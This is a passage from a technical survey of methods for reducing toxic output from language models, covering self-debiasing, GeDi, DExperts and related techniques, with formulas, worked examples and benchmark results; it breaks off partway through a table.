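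Repeating the instruction reduces toxicity up to a point. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that the toxicity of an instruction-tuned Mistral model levelled off after about six rounds on average. They also tracked the model's activations with a probe trained on toxic and harmless comments. Instructions to avoid toxic language moved the activations towards the harmless side, but a single instruction to be offensive immediately moved them back, even after several rounds of instructions to avoid toxicity. The instruction seems to select between two kinds of text that the model can already tell apart.

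### Whether instruction tuning supplies the knowledge

All of these rewriting experiments used instruction-tuned models. Developers train such models on example instructions and answers, and often then on human preferences. Some of that material deals with harmful language, so a model could learn what toxicity is after pretraining, in which case filtering the pretraining text would hurt self-diagnosis less.

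Zhang and colleagues asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to label 10,000 ToxiGen statements, answering 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. Both versions caught every toxic statement, but the base model also flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.1% for the tuned model. They reported scores of 0.734 for the base model and 0.995 for the tuned model, where guessing would score 0.5.

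The measure makes the gain in knowledge look larger than it is. Both scores equal 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so they depend on the model's final 0 or 1 and not on how strongly it favoured that answer. The base model's errors were all false alarms, which a different cut-off can correct. With a cut-off adjusted like the one Schick and colleagues used, the base model might have scored much closer to its tuned version.

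The tuned model's score may also overstate how well it detects toxicity. It flagged every toxic statement, although human annotators had judged about one in 20 of ToxiGen's toxic examples not to be hate speech. ToxiGen has been public since 2022, so its statements may have been in the training data. Liu, Mao and colleagues chose their model partly because the instruction-tuning data of some open models included the usual toxicity tests. A smaller tuned Llama scored 0.69 on tweets with implicit hate, compared with 0.93 on ToxiGen.

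Instruction tuning helps a model use what it already knows. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that GPT-2 XL wrote toxic text for 41% of prompts without a safety instruction, 39% with a short one before the prompt, and 45% with a longer one. The paper suggests that this may be because a model without instruction tuning cannot make sense of such a request. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) cites research suggesting that tuning teaches models to recognise the words of an instruction and so to retrieve relevant knowledge.

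Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on whether tuning can replace pretraining, using models that had read different amounts of toxic text. After tuning on 150,000 general instructions, probes on every model became better at separating toxic from harmless comments, including the model that had read the least toxic text. But the models that had read toxic posts without learning to write them kept the best balance between recognising toxic text and avoiding it. Instruction tuning added to what the models had learned in pretraining, which still mattered. Casanova and colleagues say they cannot tell from their own results which stage of training gives a model its concept of toxicity, because they had no base models to compare.

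### What would be left on a filtered base model

Schick and colleagues did not test self-diagnosis on a filtered base model, so what follows is inference. The formula would still return a score for every text, but the score would mean something only if the model could connect the words of the description to the text in quotation marks.

A model trained on filtered text would still learn the word "rude" from novels, advice columns and news reports, but it would have seen fewer rude remarks alongside that word or someone's objection. The description can then name what the model should detect without giving it examples.

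Filtering toxic text out of the training data would probably weaken a model's ability to recognise some kinds of toxicity more than others. Crime fiction alone would teach a model that "I'm going to hunt you down!" is a threat, because the sentence uses ordinary words. But a slur that the filter had removed almost everywhere would be little more than an unfamiliar string of letters to the model, and asking whether a text contains "negative or hateful language targeting someone because of their identity" would not help the model recognise it.

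Experiments on unfiltered models also suggest that prompts draw out a model's existing knowledge much better than they supply new knowledge. The smallest GPT-2 did about as well as chance even when given Perspective's full description of toxicity, while larger models could identify toxic text without a full description. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) found that instructions to avoid harm helped most when the model already ranked the right answer first.

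Labelled examples might restore a filtered model's ability to recognise toxic text, though training on them seems to work better than putting them in the prompt. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model tuned on hate-speech tasks clearly outperformed the same model with only a prompt, and adding examples to the prompt did not help. But a filtered model tuned this way would get its knowledge of toxic language from labelled data, as GeDi and DExperts do.

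## How self-debiasing lowers the probability of toxic words

Self-debiasing uses the same short descriptions of unwanted language as self-diagnosis, but it acts while the model is writing. It compares the model's predictions with and without a line that invites toxic text. Schick and colleagues designed it to work without training data or changes to the model's weights.

### The calculation at each step

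The program first gives the model the text so far, x, and records the probability of every possible next token. It then puts the line "The following text contains y:" in front of x and records the probabilities again. For toxicity, y is "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The difference for a token w is

Δ(w) = P(w | x) − P(w | line, x)

A negative difference means that the line made the token more likely. Only these tokens lose probability. The program multiplies the token's original probability by a factor that depends on the size of the rise:

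factor(w) = 1, if Δ(w) ≥ 0

factor(w) = exp(λ × Δ(w)), but never less than 0.01, if Δ(w) < 0

The constant λ sets how severe the penalty is. Finally, the program divides the resulting values by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

A simpler rule would give probability 0 to every token that the line makes more likely. Schick and colleagues rejected it because one such token in a test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. They added the floor of 0.01 for a similar reason, since the computer sometimes rounded the factor to zero at high values of λ.

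Multiplying a token's probability by exp(λ × Δ) has the same effect as adding λ × Δ to its logit. Self-debiasing therefore lowers the logits of tokens whose probability the line raises, and the floor limits the reduction to 4.6.

The method can also target several attributes at once. The program runs the model with a separate line for each attribute and uses the largest rise in each token's probability. With the six attributes that Perspective scores, this takes seven runs per token instead of one. It also makes a harmless word more likely to lose probability, because a rise after any one of the six lines is enough.

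### Strong signals, weak signals and noise

Suppose a token normally has a probability of 0.20 and the toxic line raises it to 0.35. With λ at 10, the normal probability is multiplied by exp(−1.5), or 0.22, which lowers it to about 0.045. If no other token loses probability, renormalising raises it slightly, to 0.053. If the toxic line raises the probability only to 0.21, as it might in a model that has learned little about toxic text, the factor is exp(−0.1), or 0.90, and the probability falls only to about 0.18.

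The table compares these cases with two others. The last two columns give the token's probability before renormalising.

| Case | Usual probability | After the toxic line | With λ = 10 | With λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| Weak signal | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.181 | 0.074 |
| Rare word, ten times as likely | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Word that becomes less likely | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

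Raising λ to 100 makes the weak signal useful, because the token loses almost two thirds of its probability. But every other token that rises from 0.20 to 0.21 loses the same share, whatever the reason for the rise. If the line made the model expect a slightly more formal sentence and "the" rose from 0.20 to 0.21, "the" would also drop to 0.074.

Some noise of this kind is unavoidable. Almost any text placed before the prompt shifts the probabilities a little, and because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, text that makes some tokens less likely must make others more likely. The method will therefore almost always penalise some tokens, even in a model that has learned nothing about toxic language.

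The penalty also depends on how many percentage points a word's probability rises, and not on how many times more likely the word becomes. To halve a token's probability, the toxic line must raise it by 6.9 points when λ is 10 and by 0.7 points when λ is 100. A slur that goes from 0.1% to 1% has become ten times as likely, yet it keeps 91% of its probability when λ is 10. DExperts subtracts logits, so its penalty depends on the ratio. Filtering the training text makes slurs rarer, so in a filtered model the toxic line might still make a slur many times more likely without raising its probability by enough points for self-debiasing to have much effect.

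### Why the line asks for toxic text

Schick and colleagues give several reasons for asking the model for toxic text and then avoiding it, instead of asking for clean text directly. One is that a request for clean text would usually need a negation, such as "The following text does not contain a threat", and language models of the time often handled negation badly.

Even a model that understood the negation might respond unhelpfully, because people rarely say that a text is not racist unless someone could take it for racist. After "The following text is not racist:", a sentence like "the sun is shining" would surprise a human reader, and a model trained on human writing would give it a low probability. The prompt would therefore push the continuation towards the subject of racism.

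Self-debiasing interferes less. If the toxic line makes neither of two words more likely, their relative probability stays the same. But the line also makes some harmless words more likely, and the method then penalises them. For example, a line announcing a threat probably raises the probability of "police" and "afraid". Schick and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm often suppresses harmless words.

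The argument about negation does not rule out a request in positive terms. In *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) put an instruction before the prompt, asking the model to be, for example, "positive, polite, respectful", and then let it write normally. This method needs no second run of the model and does not change its probabilities directly, but it helps only if the model follows instructions.

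### Results on GPT-2 XL

Schick and colleagues tested the method on the 1,225 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, targeting all six attributes at once. GPT-2 XL generated 20 tokens after each prompt using beam search, which kept the three most probable partial texts at each step. They scored the texts with Perspective, using the usual cut-off of 0.5, and measured perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles.

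Self-debiasing was compared with two other methods. One is a word filter that stops the model from writing any of the 403 words and phrases that Google used to filter C4. The other fine-tunes GPT-2 XL on 10,000 web documents that Perspective rated below 0.25 for every attribute.

| Method | Toxic texts | Average over six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unchanged | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
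| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Self-debiasing with keywords, λ = 100 | 36.9% | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | 27.2% | not given |
| Word filter and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | 22.2% | not given |
| Fine-tuning | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 40.8% | 25.0% | 18.9 |

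With λ at 10, self-debiasing cut average toxicity by about a quarter and barely raised perplexity. It did about as well as the word filter without banning any word outright, and it reduced toxicity further when Schick and colleagues combined it with either baseline.

Raising λ from 10 to 50 lowered the share of toxic texts by 11 points, while raising it from 50 to 100 lowered the share by only 5 more and increased perplexity faster. This is probably because, at λ = 50, the formula already gives the minimum factor of 0.01 to any token whose probability rises by more than 9 points, so a further increase mostly affects tokens with smaller rises. Wikipedia articles contain little abuse, so the higher perplexity on them comes mainly from penalties on harmless words.

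Beam search limits what the test can show about rare words. It favours the most probable text, so a slur with a probability of 1% seldom appears in the output, with or without self-debiasing. The standard version of the benchmark samples 25 continuations at random, which makes such words much more likely to appear.

For 100 of the prompts, three crowdworkers judged each text from the unchanged model and from the self-debiased version (λ = 100). They rated 39.0% of the unchanged model's texts as toxic, compared with 19.7% of the self-debiased ones. Perspective classified far more texts as toxic, but the relative drop was similar, from 69% to 31%. The crowdworkers also rated 87.0% of the self-debiased texts as fluent, compared with 83.3% of the unchanged model's, so the higher perplexity did no visible harm to the model's own writing. Agreement among the crowdworkers was only moderate. Schick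 and colleagues caution that untrained crowdworkers judge by their own biases, and that the test did not involve groups with more contextual knowledge, such as fact checkers and anti-hate groups.

The method fails in some of the published examples. One prompt quotes a police report in which a man swears at a mother and starts a new threat. Without self-debiasing, GPT-2 XL continued with "I'm going to kill you" three times, and with λ at 10 it wrote the same text, probably because the prompt had already made the threat almost certain. If a token has a probability of 0.95 and the toxic line raises it to 0.97, the penalty at λ = 10 lowers it only to 0.94 after renormalising. Self-debiasing may therefore work least well on the prompts most likely to lead to abuse.

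In other examples, Perspective's scores were wrong. A harmless instruction to put a semen sample in a glass tube scored 0.79 for toxicity, and a sentence calling someone "a big shot" scored 0.76 as a threat. The real failure rate is therefore probably lower than the rate based on Perspective's scores.

The method also evaluates each word using only the text before it. In "He told her to kill the lights", "kill" may look like the start of a threat until "the lights" follows. Beam search reduces this problem a little by keeping several candidate versions of the text during generation.

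### Whether the description does the work

If self-debiasing works as intended, the result should depend on what the line describes. The keyword test gives some support for this. When Schick and colleagues replaced the descriptions with single words and short phrases such as "rude" and "sexually explicit", the average at λ = 100 was 22.3%, compared with 17.6% for the full descriptions. GPT-2 XL seems to have used the longer wording.

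Morabito and colleagues proposed a stricter check and tested it on self-debiasing. They replaced the prompt's description of toxic language with "polite, respectful, or reasonable language". If self-debiasing lowers the probability of words that the description makes more likely, this change should suppress polite words and make the output more toxic. They also replaced the description with random letters, which should remove most of the benefit. They repeated both tests on neutral prompts. They conclude that the good results of debiasing methods do not always come from the intended mechanism.

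A meaningless line used in place of the description of toxic language could plausibly reduce toxicity too. The hardest prompts were chosen because several models continued them with toxic text, so the most probable continuation is often toxic. The line shifts the probabilities at random, and the method then penalises some of the most probable words. Anything that steers a model away from its most probable word will sometimes replace an insult with something harmless. A drop in toxicity on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the description, and a filtered model could show such a drop without knowing much about toxic language.

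### Whether exposure to biased text helped RoBERTa

Schick and colleagues also tested self-debiasing on stereotypes, using CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype more strongly, as in "fat people can never really be attractive" and the same sentence about thin people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 50 is ideal. For this test, the line says that the text "discriminates against people because of their" race, gender or other characteristic.

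With λ at 50, BERT-base's score fell from 60.5 to 56.8, BERT-large's from 59.7 to 56.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 65.5 to 58.8. Schick and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa improved the most because, unlike BERT, it was trained on biased web text.

If they are right, filtering the training text would weaken the method. But RoBERTa started further from 50 and had more room to improve. Self-debiasing removed 43% of its distance from 50, compared with 35% and 34% for the BERT models, so RoBERTa's advantage is much smaller in relative terms. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in other ways, including the amount of text it was trained on, and Schick and colleagues did not vary exposure on its own.

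An independent test gives the idea little support. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) ran self-debiasing on the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are closer in size. They used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a larger collection in which the model also chooses between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical wording. The table shows each model's score before self-debiasing and how many points closer to 50 it moved afterward.

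| Test | BERT before | BERT's gain | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 60.3 | 0.9 | 66.3 | 1.3 |
| StereoSet, race | 57.0 | 2.7 | 61.7 | 2.9 |
| StereoSet, religion | 59.7 | 2.4 | 64.3 | 1.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 57.3 | 5.0 | 60.2 | 3.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 62.3 | 5.6 | 63.6 | 1.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 62.9 | 6.7 | 60.0 | 8.6 |

RoBERTa started further from 50 than BERT on five of the six tests but gained more on only three. Its average gain was 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 for BERT. GPT-2 small, which was trained only on web pages, gained 3.0. RoBERTa's largest lead, on religion in CrowS-Pairs, amounts to two of that category's 105 sentence pairs.

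These scores are too noisy to show that exposure makes no difference. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses CrowS-Pairs because it is widespread, but notes that the dataset is noisy and includes sentences that do not bring out the stereotype they are meant to test. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would score a perfect 50, so a method can seem to reduce bias by making the model worse at language. This may account for some of BERT's gain, because the model's equivalent of perplexity rose from 4.5 to 5.5 under self-debiasing for gender. Meade and colleagues still rated self-debiasing the strongest of the five techniques they compared.

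In Schick and colleagues' own test, self-debiasing worsened all three models' scores on sexual orientation. One pair in the test consists of a sentence that you can't trust gay guys and another that you can't trust straight guys. Both sentences discriminate, so the line describing the bias may make both more likely, in which case the penalty does not favour the less stereotypical one.

### Tests on larger and newer models

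In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues at Meta (2023) tested self-debiasing on GPT-2 XL and the much larger BlenderBot 3, a conversational model with 175 billion parameters. They used six sets of prompts and measured either toxicity or negative regard (disrespect towards a group). They compared self-debiasing with prompting, which here means placing a written instruction before the text.

On GPT-2 XL, self-debiasing reduced these rates by 46% on average. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.66% to 0.59% on RealToxicityPrompts and from 11.9% to 6.3% on ToxiGen. Prompting made the model slightly more toxic on all four toxicity prompt sets.

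On BlenderBot 3, by contrast, prompting worked better than self-debiasing. Prompting reduced toxicity and negative regard by 28% on average, while self-debiasing lowered the rates slightly on three sets of prompts and raised them on the other three. With self-debiasing, the share of toxic outputs rose from 2.18% to 2.82% on RealToxicityPrompts and from 0.57% to 1.60% on prompts from Wikipedia articles. Human ratings were more favourable and suggested that all the methods judged could reduce bias in BlenderBot 3.

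Esiobu and colleagues suggest that a very large model can follow an instruction well but is harder to influence by reweighting single words. This is only a guess, because BlenderBot 3 also has different training data, and some of its self-debiasing runs used a random 10% of the prompts to save time. The result weakens the case against asking for clean text, since a direct instruction worked better on the larger model. Self-debiasing can also fail on a model that knows plenty of toxic language. A lack of toxic training text is unlikely to explain the failure, because BlenderBot 3 was more toxic than GPT-2 XL on all four toxicity tests.

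*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) compares self-debiasing with the method it introduces, SASA, which adjusts the probability of each next word using the model's internal representation of the text. At a similar perplexity of about 15, toxicity was 0.380 with self-debiasing and 0.267 with SASA. But Saglam and Kalogerias found that SASA barely reduced toxicity for GPT-2 Large at temperature 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely word. At least 62% of the hardest prompts led to a toxic continuation with SASA, compared with 64% without it. SASA's advantage over self-debiasing may therefore depend on the sampling settings.

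Saglam and Kalogerias list 13 earlier detoxification methods, of which only self-debiasing needs nothing beyond a prompt template. Their experiments on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 did not include it, so they do not show how it performs on recent base models.

*Self-Debias* (2026), a newer method with almost the same name, trains a model to correct its own biased answers instead of comparing probabilities while the model writes. Before this training, asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to correct itself lowered its average score on bias tests by 9.5 points. After the training, self-correction improved the score at every stage.

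## How GeDi scores each next word with a second model

Self-debiasing gets both of its predictions from the model that writes the text, so it can only suppress words that this model associates with toxic language. GeDi, short for "generative discriminator" (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021), also compares two predictions, but they come from a smaller second model trained on labelled comments. This second model only scores the words that the main model might write next.

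### A model that predicts text according to a label

The guide is a class-conditional model. To make one, researchers put a word that stands for "toxic" or "non-toxic" before each comment in a labelled collection, then train a pretrained model further on this text to predict each next token. The model learns that insults are more likely after the "toxic" label than after the "non-toxic" one.

Such a model could write polite text by itself if the program started each passage with the non-toxic label, but the text would also sound like the training comments. Krause and colleagues used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where people argue about edits and sources, so a story written this way might drift into a dispute over an article. GeDi avoids this by leaving the writing to the main model.

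### From two predictions to one probability

At each step the program runs the guide twice on the text so far, once after each label. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text is non-toxic if token w comes next. For the first token, with both labels equally likely beforehand, the rule is

P(non-toxic | w) = P(w | non-toxic) / (P(w | non-toxic) + P(w | toxic))

If the guide gives a word a probability of 0.05 after the non-toxic label and 0.15 after the toxic one, the result is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. This assumes that the two labels are equally likely to begin with. If 90% of texts were non-toxic, the same two predictions would give 0.75.

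The division also removes most of the effect of the training comments' style on the score. A word such as "article" is common on Wikipedia's discussion pages whether or not the writer is rude. If it has a probability of 0.02 after both labels, its score is 0.5, the same as a rare word with a probability of 0.0001 after both. Words about a topic that attracts more abuse than others will still have different probabilities after the two labels.

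An ordinary classifier would be much slower because it gives each text a single score. To compare every possible next token, a program would have to add each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to the text in turn and run the classifier on each result. The guide predicts the whole vocabulary at once, so two runs supply both numbers for every token.

### Scaling by length

After the first token, the score has to take the earlier text into account. Let N be the product of the probabilities that the guide gives to all t tokens, including the candidate, after the non-toxic label, and let T be the same product after the toxic label. With equally likely labels, GeDi computes

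P(non-toxic | all t tokens) = N^(α/t) / (N^(α/t) + T^(α/t))

Without the exponent α/t, small differences at each token add up and make the guide overconfident. If each of 20 tokens is 1.2 times as likely after the toxic label, T is 38 times as large as N, and the guide gives the text a 2.5% chance of being non-toxic, although no single token is strong evidence of toxicity. Dividing the exponent by t turns the product into an average per token. With α = 1, the same text gets a 45% chance. The guide learns α in training.

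Scaling also reduces the influence of each new word. If the first 19 tokens are neutral and the twentieth is three times as likely after the toxic label as after the non-toxic one, its score is 49% with α at 1, compared with 25% if it had been the first token. GeDi needs a second exponent to turn such small differences into a clear preference.

### Combining the score with the main model

The program multiplies the main model's probability for each token by the guide's score raised to the power ω, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

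new P(w) ∝ P_main(w) × P(non-toxic | text so far, w)^ω

The table shows the effect on three possible first tokens, with α at 1.

| Token | After "non-toxic" | After "toxic" | Score | ω = 0 | ω = 1 | ω = 3 | ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 30% | 16% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| Neutral word | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50% | 53% | 41% | 4% |
| Polite word | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 20% | 32% | 56% | 96% |

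At ω = 10, the insult is gone, but the neutral word has also lost most of its probability. Self-debiasing lowers a word's probability only if the toxic line makes the word more likely, whereas GeDi favours words typical of the non-toxic comments over words typical of neither label. A strong setting can therefore change the subject as well as the tone.

GeDi's default for ω is 30, which would be extreme without length scaling. A first token that is three times as likely after the non-toxic label as after the toxic one would gain a factor of 3^30, or about 200 trillion, over a token with the reverse ratio. With length scaling and α at 1, the same comparison for the twentieth token in a neutral text gives a factor of about five.

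Finally, the program removes weak candidates by setting their probability to zero, which multiplication alone can't do. It adds tokens in order of non-toxic score, highest first, until they hold a set share, ρ, of the new probability. It also keeps every token whose score exceeds a second threshold, τ. If ρ is 0.8 and τ is high, the program keeps the polite and neutral words in the table at ω = 1, since together they hold 84%, and removes the insult.

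### Training the guide to tell the labels apart

Next-token training alone may produce a guide that hardly uses its label. Most words in a comment have nothing to do with toxicity, so a model can predict them well and ignore whether "toxic" or "non-toxic" came first. In the preprint version, *GeDi* (2020), the training therefore mixes two losses:

L_g = average of −log P(next token | earlier tokens, correct label)

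L_d = average of −log P(correct label | whole comment)

L = λ × L_g + (1 − λ) × L_d

The generative loss, L_g, is lower when the guide predicts words well. The discriminative loss, L_d, uses the length-scaled formula above and is lower when the guide predicts the label well. If the word in the first example were a whole comment labelled toxic, L_g would be −log 0.15 = 1.90 and L_d would be −log 0.75 = 0.29. Lowering L_d requires moving the guide's two predictions further apart, even if this makes it slightly worse at predicting words. That is acceptable because the main model generates the text.

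### Results and speed

Krause and colleagues used a guide model with 345 million parameters to detoxify GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. They trained the guide on Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public set of comments that people had labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and hatred of groups. People rated 100 samples from each model for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3 and judged their language quality. Krause and colleagues report that GeDi made GPT-2 XL significantly less toxic without a loss of quality, though a test of this size can detect only a large effect.

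Saglam and Kalogerias added GeDi to GPT-2 Large in their low-temperature test on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. It cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 64% to 25%, and the average highest toxicity score from 0.59 to 0.30. Perplexity rose from 4.1 to 7.5, so the output was less fluent by this measure. The rise partly reflects the method's purpose, since text that avoids a model's most likely continuations will also be less likely under a similar model.

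GeDi's main practical advantage in 2020 was its speed. In the preprint, GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM (plug and play language models), until then the leading method for steering a model as it writes. GeDi was about 33 times as fast as PPLM and added less than 60% to the main model's time per token. PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the main model's activations. Before the model chooses each token, PPLM adjusts the activations several times using the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change them to lower the toxicity score.

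### What happens to minority dialects and identity words

A guide model that learns from labelled comments also learns the labellers' mistakes. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GeDi alongside PPLM, fine-tuning on non-toxic text, and a filter that picks the least toxic of ten outputs. They detoxified a medium-sized GPT-2 and trained the methods on Civil Comments, another of Jigsaw's public datasets. Their test texts were non-toxic tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

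Every method tested increased perplexity on these tweets more for African-American English and identity words than for White-Aligned English. PPLM, for example, multiplied it by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting of ω tested, perplexity on African-American English was almost 400 times as high as on White-Aligned English.

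The perplexity of 400 exaggerates the loss of quality a user would notice. A model can give one person's exact sentence almost no probability and still write a sensible continuation of its own. Perplexity is extremely sensitive to any token with a probability near zero, and GeDi's default ω of 30 made perplexity almost infinite, so Xu and colleagues used an ω of 0.3 for their main comparison.

Xu and colleagues therefore also had the models continue the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the unmodified GPT-2. More than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic. Annotators judged it more relevant only half as often after African-American English prompts as after White-Aligned ones. In one published example, GeDi continued an African-American English tweet with nonsense about an unlimited number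 of visitors. These ratings are somewhat uncertain because Xu and colleagues argue that crowdworkers often misread African-American English, and raters who do so may also misjudge its fluency and style.

They trace the problem to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English mark harmless comments in it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. The word "gay" therefore becomes more likely after the toxic label, its score drops below 0.5, and GeDi suppresses it even in a friendly sentence. Contrasting the labels cannot cancel this bias, because the dialect and the identity words do appear more often in the comments labeled toxic. Raising ω makes the suppression worse.

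Welbl and colleagues later found the same pattern in models trained on filtered text, with no guide, but they questioned some of the evidence for it. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, and filtering its training text with Perspective made it worse at predicting the sentences about women. They also criticise comparisons like the one Xu and colleagues ran, which can magnify small differences between two harmless texts. Their annotators rated continuations of prompts in the two dialects as about equally toxic, although Perspective had scored the continuations of African-American English prompts as more toxic.

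Newer scoring models still treat the dialects differently. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. They used grammar and spelling rules to translate a benchmark into African-American English. On the translated version, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, with a significant drop for 12 of them. All 17 scored the translated answers lower than the originals, but only six preferred the mainstream version in human-written pairs. Speakers had rated the naturalness of the rules' output at about 3 out of 5, so awkward writing may explain some of the penalty on translated text.

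*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also tries to correct the bias inside the model. It computes the difference between a model's activations on paired sentences in the two dialects, then adds that difference in four layers during generation so that the model replies in the dialect of the prompt. This method could be tried alongside a guide like GeDi's, but it would not correct the guide's scores.

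### Methods that use an outside toxicity scorer

The simplest way to use an outside scorer is to generate several texts and keep the one that scores best. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01 from a separate classifier, or the least toxic one if none scored that low. Over 25 continuations per toxic prompt, this cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 31%.

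Loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of what such a filter suppresses. Welbl and colleagues prove that if the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most −log(ε)/n. For ε = 0.25 and 100 tokens, that limit is 0.014, so a filter could reject three quarters of all texts about women and barely raise the loss.

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), published by Deng and Raffel in 2023, uses a reward model to score partial texts and adjusts the next-token probabilities accordingly. In Saglam and Kalogerias's test, RAD did better than GeDi at a similar perplexity. At RAD's strongest setting, 5% of prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 25% for GeDi.

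Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, changes neither the probabilities nor the weights. A model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, and TIDE adjusts these numbers until the continuation is no longer toxic. It works by trial and error. Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation they lead to. The program adds small random changes U₁ to U_N, generates a continuation for each, and estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

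g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

Here μ sets the size of the random changes. A change that raised the score a lot gets a large weight in the average, and one that lowered it gets a negative weight. The program takes a fixed-length step in the direction opposite to the average, keeps the result close to the original prompt, and repeats until the score falls below 0.5. For Llama 3.1-8B, N was 16, so each round needed 17 continuations. On GPT-2 Large, the method took about three rounds on average. The adjusted embeddings still corresponded to the same words.

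With TIDE, only 0.3% of the hardest prompts led to a toxic continuation on GPT-2 Large at a perplexity of 5.5, compared with 12% for RAD at the same perplexity. The comparison gives TIDE an advantage, because TIDE checks Perspective's score while it runs and stops as soon as the score drops below the threshold that defines success. It can take up to about nine seconds, compared with one for RAD. Its paper describes detoxification "without Training or Learning Anything", which is true of the language model, but the scorer was trained on labelled comments, as GeDi's guide was.

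### What filtering the base model would change

GeDi's knowledge of toxic language comes from the labelled comments and from the guide's pretraining. The pretraining matters because the guide begins as GPT-2, and its labels are ordinary words whose embeddings already carry meaning. Krause and colleagues showed this effect with topics instead of toxicity. A guide trained on only four topics could steer text towards new ones when given just a keyword, an ability it could not have learned from the labels.

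The main model contributes only its usual probabilities. If it were trained on filtered data and the guide came from the unfiltered GPT-2, the guide's scores would be the same, and GeDi would suppress any toxic words the main model might still generate. Welbl and colleagues' output filter gives some support for this, since its knowledge of toxicity also comes from outside the main model. On a model trained on the least toxic 22% of C4's documents, the filter cut the share of toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 41% to 8%.

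In practice, the guide and the main model need the same vocabulary, because GeDi multiplies their probabilities token by token. A guide made from GPT-2 does not fit Llama or Qwen, which is one reason Saglam and Kalogerias tested GeDi only on GPT-2. Developers of a filtered model with its own vocabulary would probably build the guide from a smaller model of the same family, filtered in the same way. The guide would then have to learn abusive language almost entirely from the labelled comments. Moderate filtering did little harm to Longpre and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers, which suggests that such a guide would work nearly as well for most toxic text. It would be most likely to miss rare slurs and coded insults that the comments do not contain.

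Filtering would not protect speakers of minority dialects from the guide's errors and might add to those errors, because it worsened the predictions of Welbl and colleagues' models more on African-American English than on White-Aligned English.

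## How DExperts subtracts a model trained on toxic comments

DExperts ("decoding-time experts") also steers a main model with models trained on labelled comments, using an expert fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic ones. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and adds the difference to the main model's logits. Unlike GeDi, it does not estimate how likely a text is to be non-toxic.

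### Combining three sets of logits

The program runs all three models on the text so far. If z(w) is the main model's logit for token w, z⁺(w) the expert's and z⁻(w) the anti-expert's, the new probabilities are

new P = softmax(z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻))

The constant α sets the strength, and Liu and colleagues used 2 in their main test. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so an equivalent form is

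new P(w) ∝ P(w) × (P⁺(w) / P⁻(w))^α

Suppose the main model gives a word a probability of 0.20, the expert 0.10 and the anti-expert 0.30. The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is one third, so with α set to 2, DExperts multiplies 0.20 by one ninth, which gives about 0.022. If the anti-expert had given the word 0.12, the result would be about 0.14. DExperts then rescales the results for all words so that they add up to 1.

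The table adds three more cases. The last column gives the values before rescaling, with α at 2.

| Case | Main model | Expert | Anti-expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
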